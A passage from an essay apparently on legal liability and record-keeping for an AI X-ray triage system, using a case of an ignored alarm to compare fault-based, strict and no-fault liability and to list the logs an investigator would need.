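The ignored X-ray alarm is a good test of these positions. At the loose threshold, the monitor raises about 37 false alarms for each true one. A radiologist who receives 15 alarms in a shift has a two-in-three chance of seeing no true ones. After months of this, the radiologist leaves an alarm for a collapsed lung unopened.

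If Elish is right, the inquiry will focus on the radiologist, who made the last mistake. By the same argument, punishing the radiologist would do little good, because the next one would face the same 37 false alarms and might hide a late response instead of reporting it.

The case for a named authority is stronger if that authority also covers the workload. Someone must have the power to change the threshold or add staff when response times get worse. If the group named only the radiologist who answers alarms, it left no one responsible for the workload.

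Shared liability handles the case best, because the fair division depends on facts that differ between hospitals:

| What the records show | Who probably bears most of the fault |
|---|---|
| One radiologist often left alarms unopened, while colleagues on similar shifts opened nearly all of theirs in time | The radiologist |
| Response times grew on every shift for months, and the group had the weekly figures | The hospital group |
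| The supplier promised a false-alarm rate of 1% but knew that it was 5% | The monitor supplier |
| An unannounced change to the model had tripled the false alarms | The provider |

Strict liability doesn't help much here. A monitor that performs as its supplier described may not be defective, even if 97% of its alarms are false. The delay in opening the image is a failure of care, which product liability doesn't cover. Strict liability would help more if a software fault had stopped the alarm from arriving.

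A no-fault scheme would compensate the patient more reliably. New Zealand's public accident insurer covers injuries caused by treatment, including harmful delays, without requiring proof of negligence. But the payment alone gives nobody a reason to improve, so the country needs separate ways to investigate and discipline.

Elsewhere, a reasonable arrangement is for the hospital to compensate the patient and then recover part of the cost from the supplier or provider under their contracts. The hospital should discipline the radiologist only for conduct that most colleagues would have avoided under the same conditions. Uber also faced too many false alarms, and its engineers wrote a one-second delay into the software. It would be odd to excuse a company for that and condemn a tired employee for the same response.

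### The records an investigator needs

Each of these divisions requires evidence. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that the plaintiffs in the Tesla case accused the company of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. An expert they hired recovered the data, and Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. Deployers should therefore not rely on a provider to hold the only copy. Mondaq's *AI Liability* predicts that evidence and causation will be central to AI disputes in England, so good records are a practical protection.

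For the X-ray service, an investigator would need:

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The image exactly as the model and monitor received it | Did an earlier step crop or damage it? |
| Versions of the model, monitor, threshold and image-preparation software | Which combination handled this patient? |
| The label and both scores | Which component was wrong, and by how much? |
| Times when the alarm was due, left the monitor, reached the worklist and appeared on a screen | Was it late, lost or unread? |
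| The time when someone opened the image, and the decision they made | How did the radiologist respond? |
| Staff on duty, and the number of other alarms waiting | Could anyone have responded in time? |
| Overrides, suspensions and changes of settings, with names and reasons | Who altered the system, and on what grounds? |
| Results of daily health checks, audits and seeded test images | Did the group know of a problem? |
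| Contracts, instructions, training records and update notices | What had each party promised or received? |

Most of these are small. If the log entry for each X-ray took 10 kilobytes, a year's 365,000 entries would need less than 4 gigabytes. The images need far more space, but the hospital already stores them. The clocks on all the machines should agree. If the model's server ran 4 minutes fast, an alarm that arrived 27 minutes after the label would appear to have taken 23 minutes and to have met the 25-minute limit.

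Keeping old versions of the software can determine whether a patient gets compensation. Suppose the monitor fails for ten days because the hospital neglected it, and the model misses 20 urgent patients. A working monitor would have flagged 60% of them, and radiologists would have recognised 70% of those as urgent, or 42% of all 20. English courts generally require proof that the negligence more likely than not caused the harm. From these averages alone, each patient can show only a 42% chance that a working monitor would have helped, so all 20 claims could fail, even though about 8 of the patients would have received help in time.

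If the hospital still has the images and the exact monitor, an expert can run the images through it. About 12 of the 20 images would trigger an alarm, and each of those patients could show a 70% chance. The other patients, roughly 8, would learn that the monitor would have missed their images.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for court cases. More than six years passed between the Key Largo crash and the verdict, and more than five between Herzberg's death and Vasquez's plea. The group should ask its lawyers how long patients have to bring a claim and keep the records at least that long, subject to privacy law. After any serious event, it should copy the logs and software versions at once, before automatic deletion or a repair removes them, and store the copy where neither the provider nor the staff involved can alter it.

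Staff will record their own mistakes more honestly if the people who investigate do not also punish. HSSIB doesn't assign blame or liability in its investigations, and US law keeps the NTSB's reports out of civil trials for damages. A hospital can follow this approach by having different people run the safety review and any disciplinary process. It should also test its records before it needs them. Every few months, someone who was not on duty at the time could pick an old alarm, try to reconstruct what happened from the files alone, and note anything they couldn't determine.
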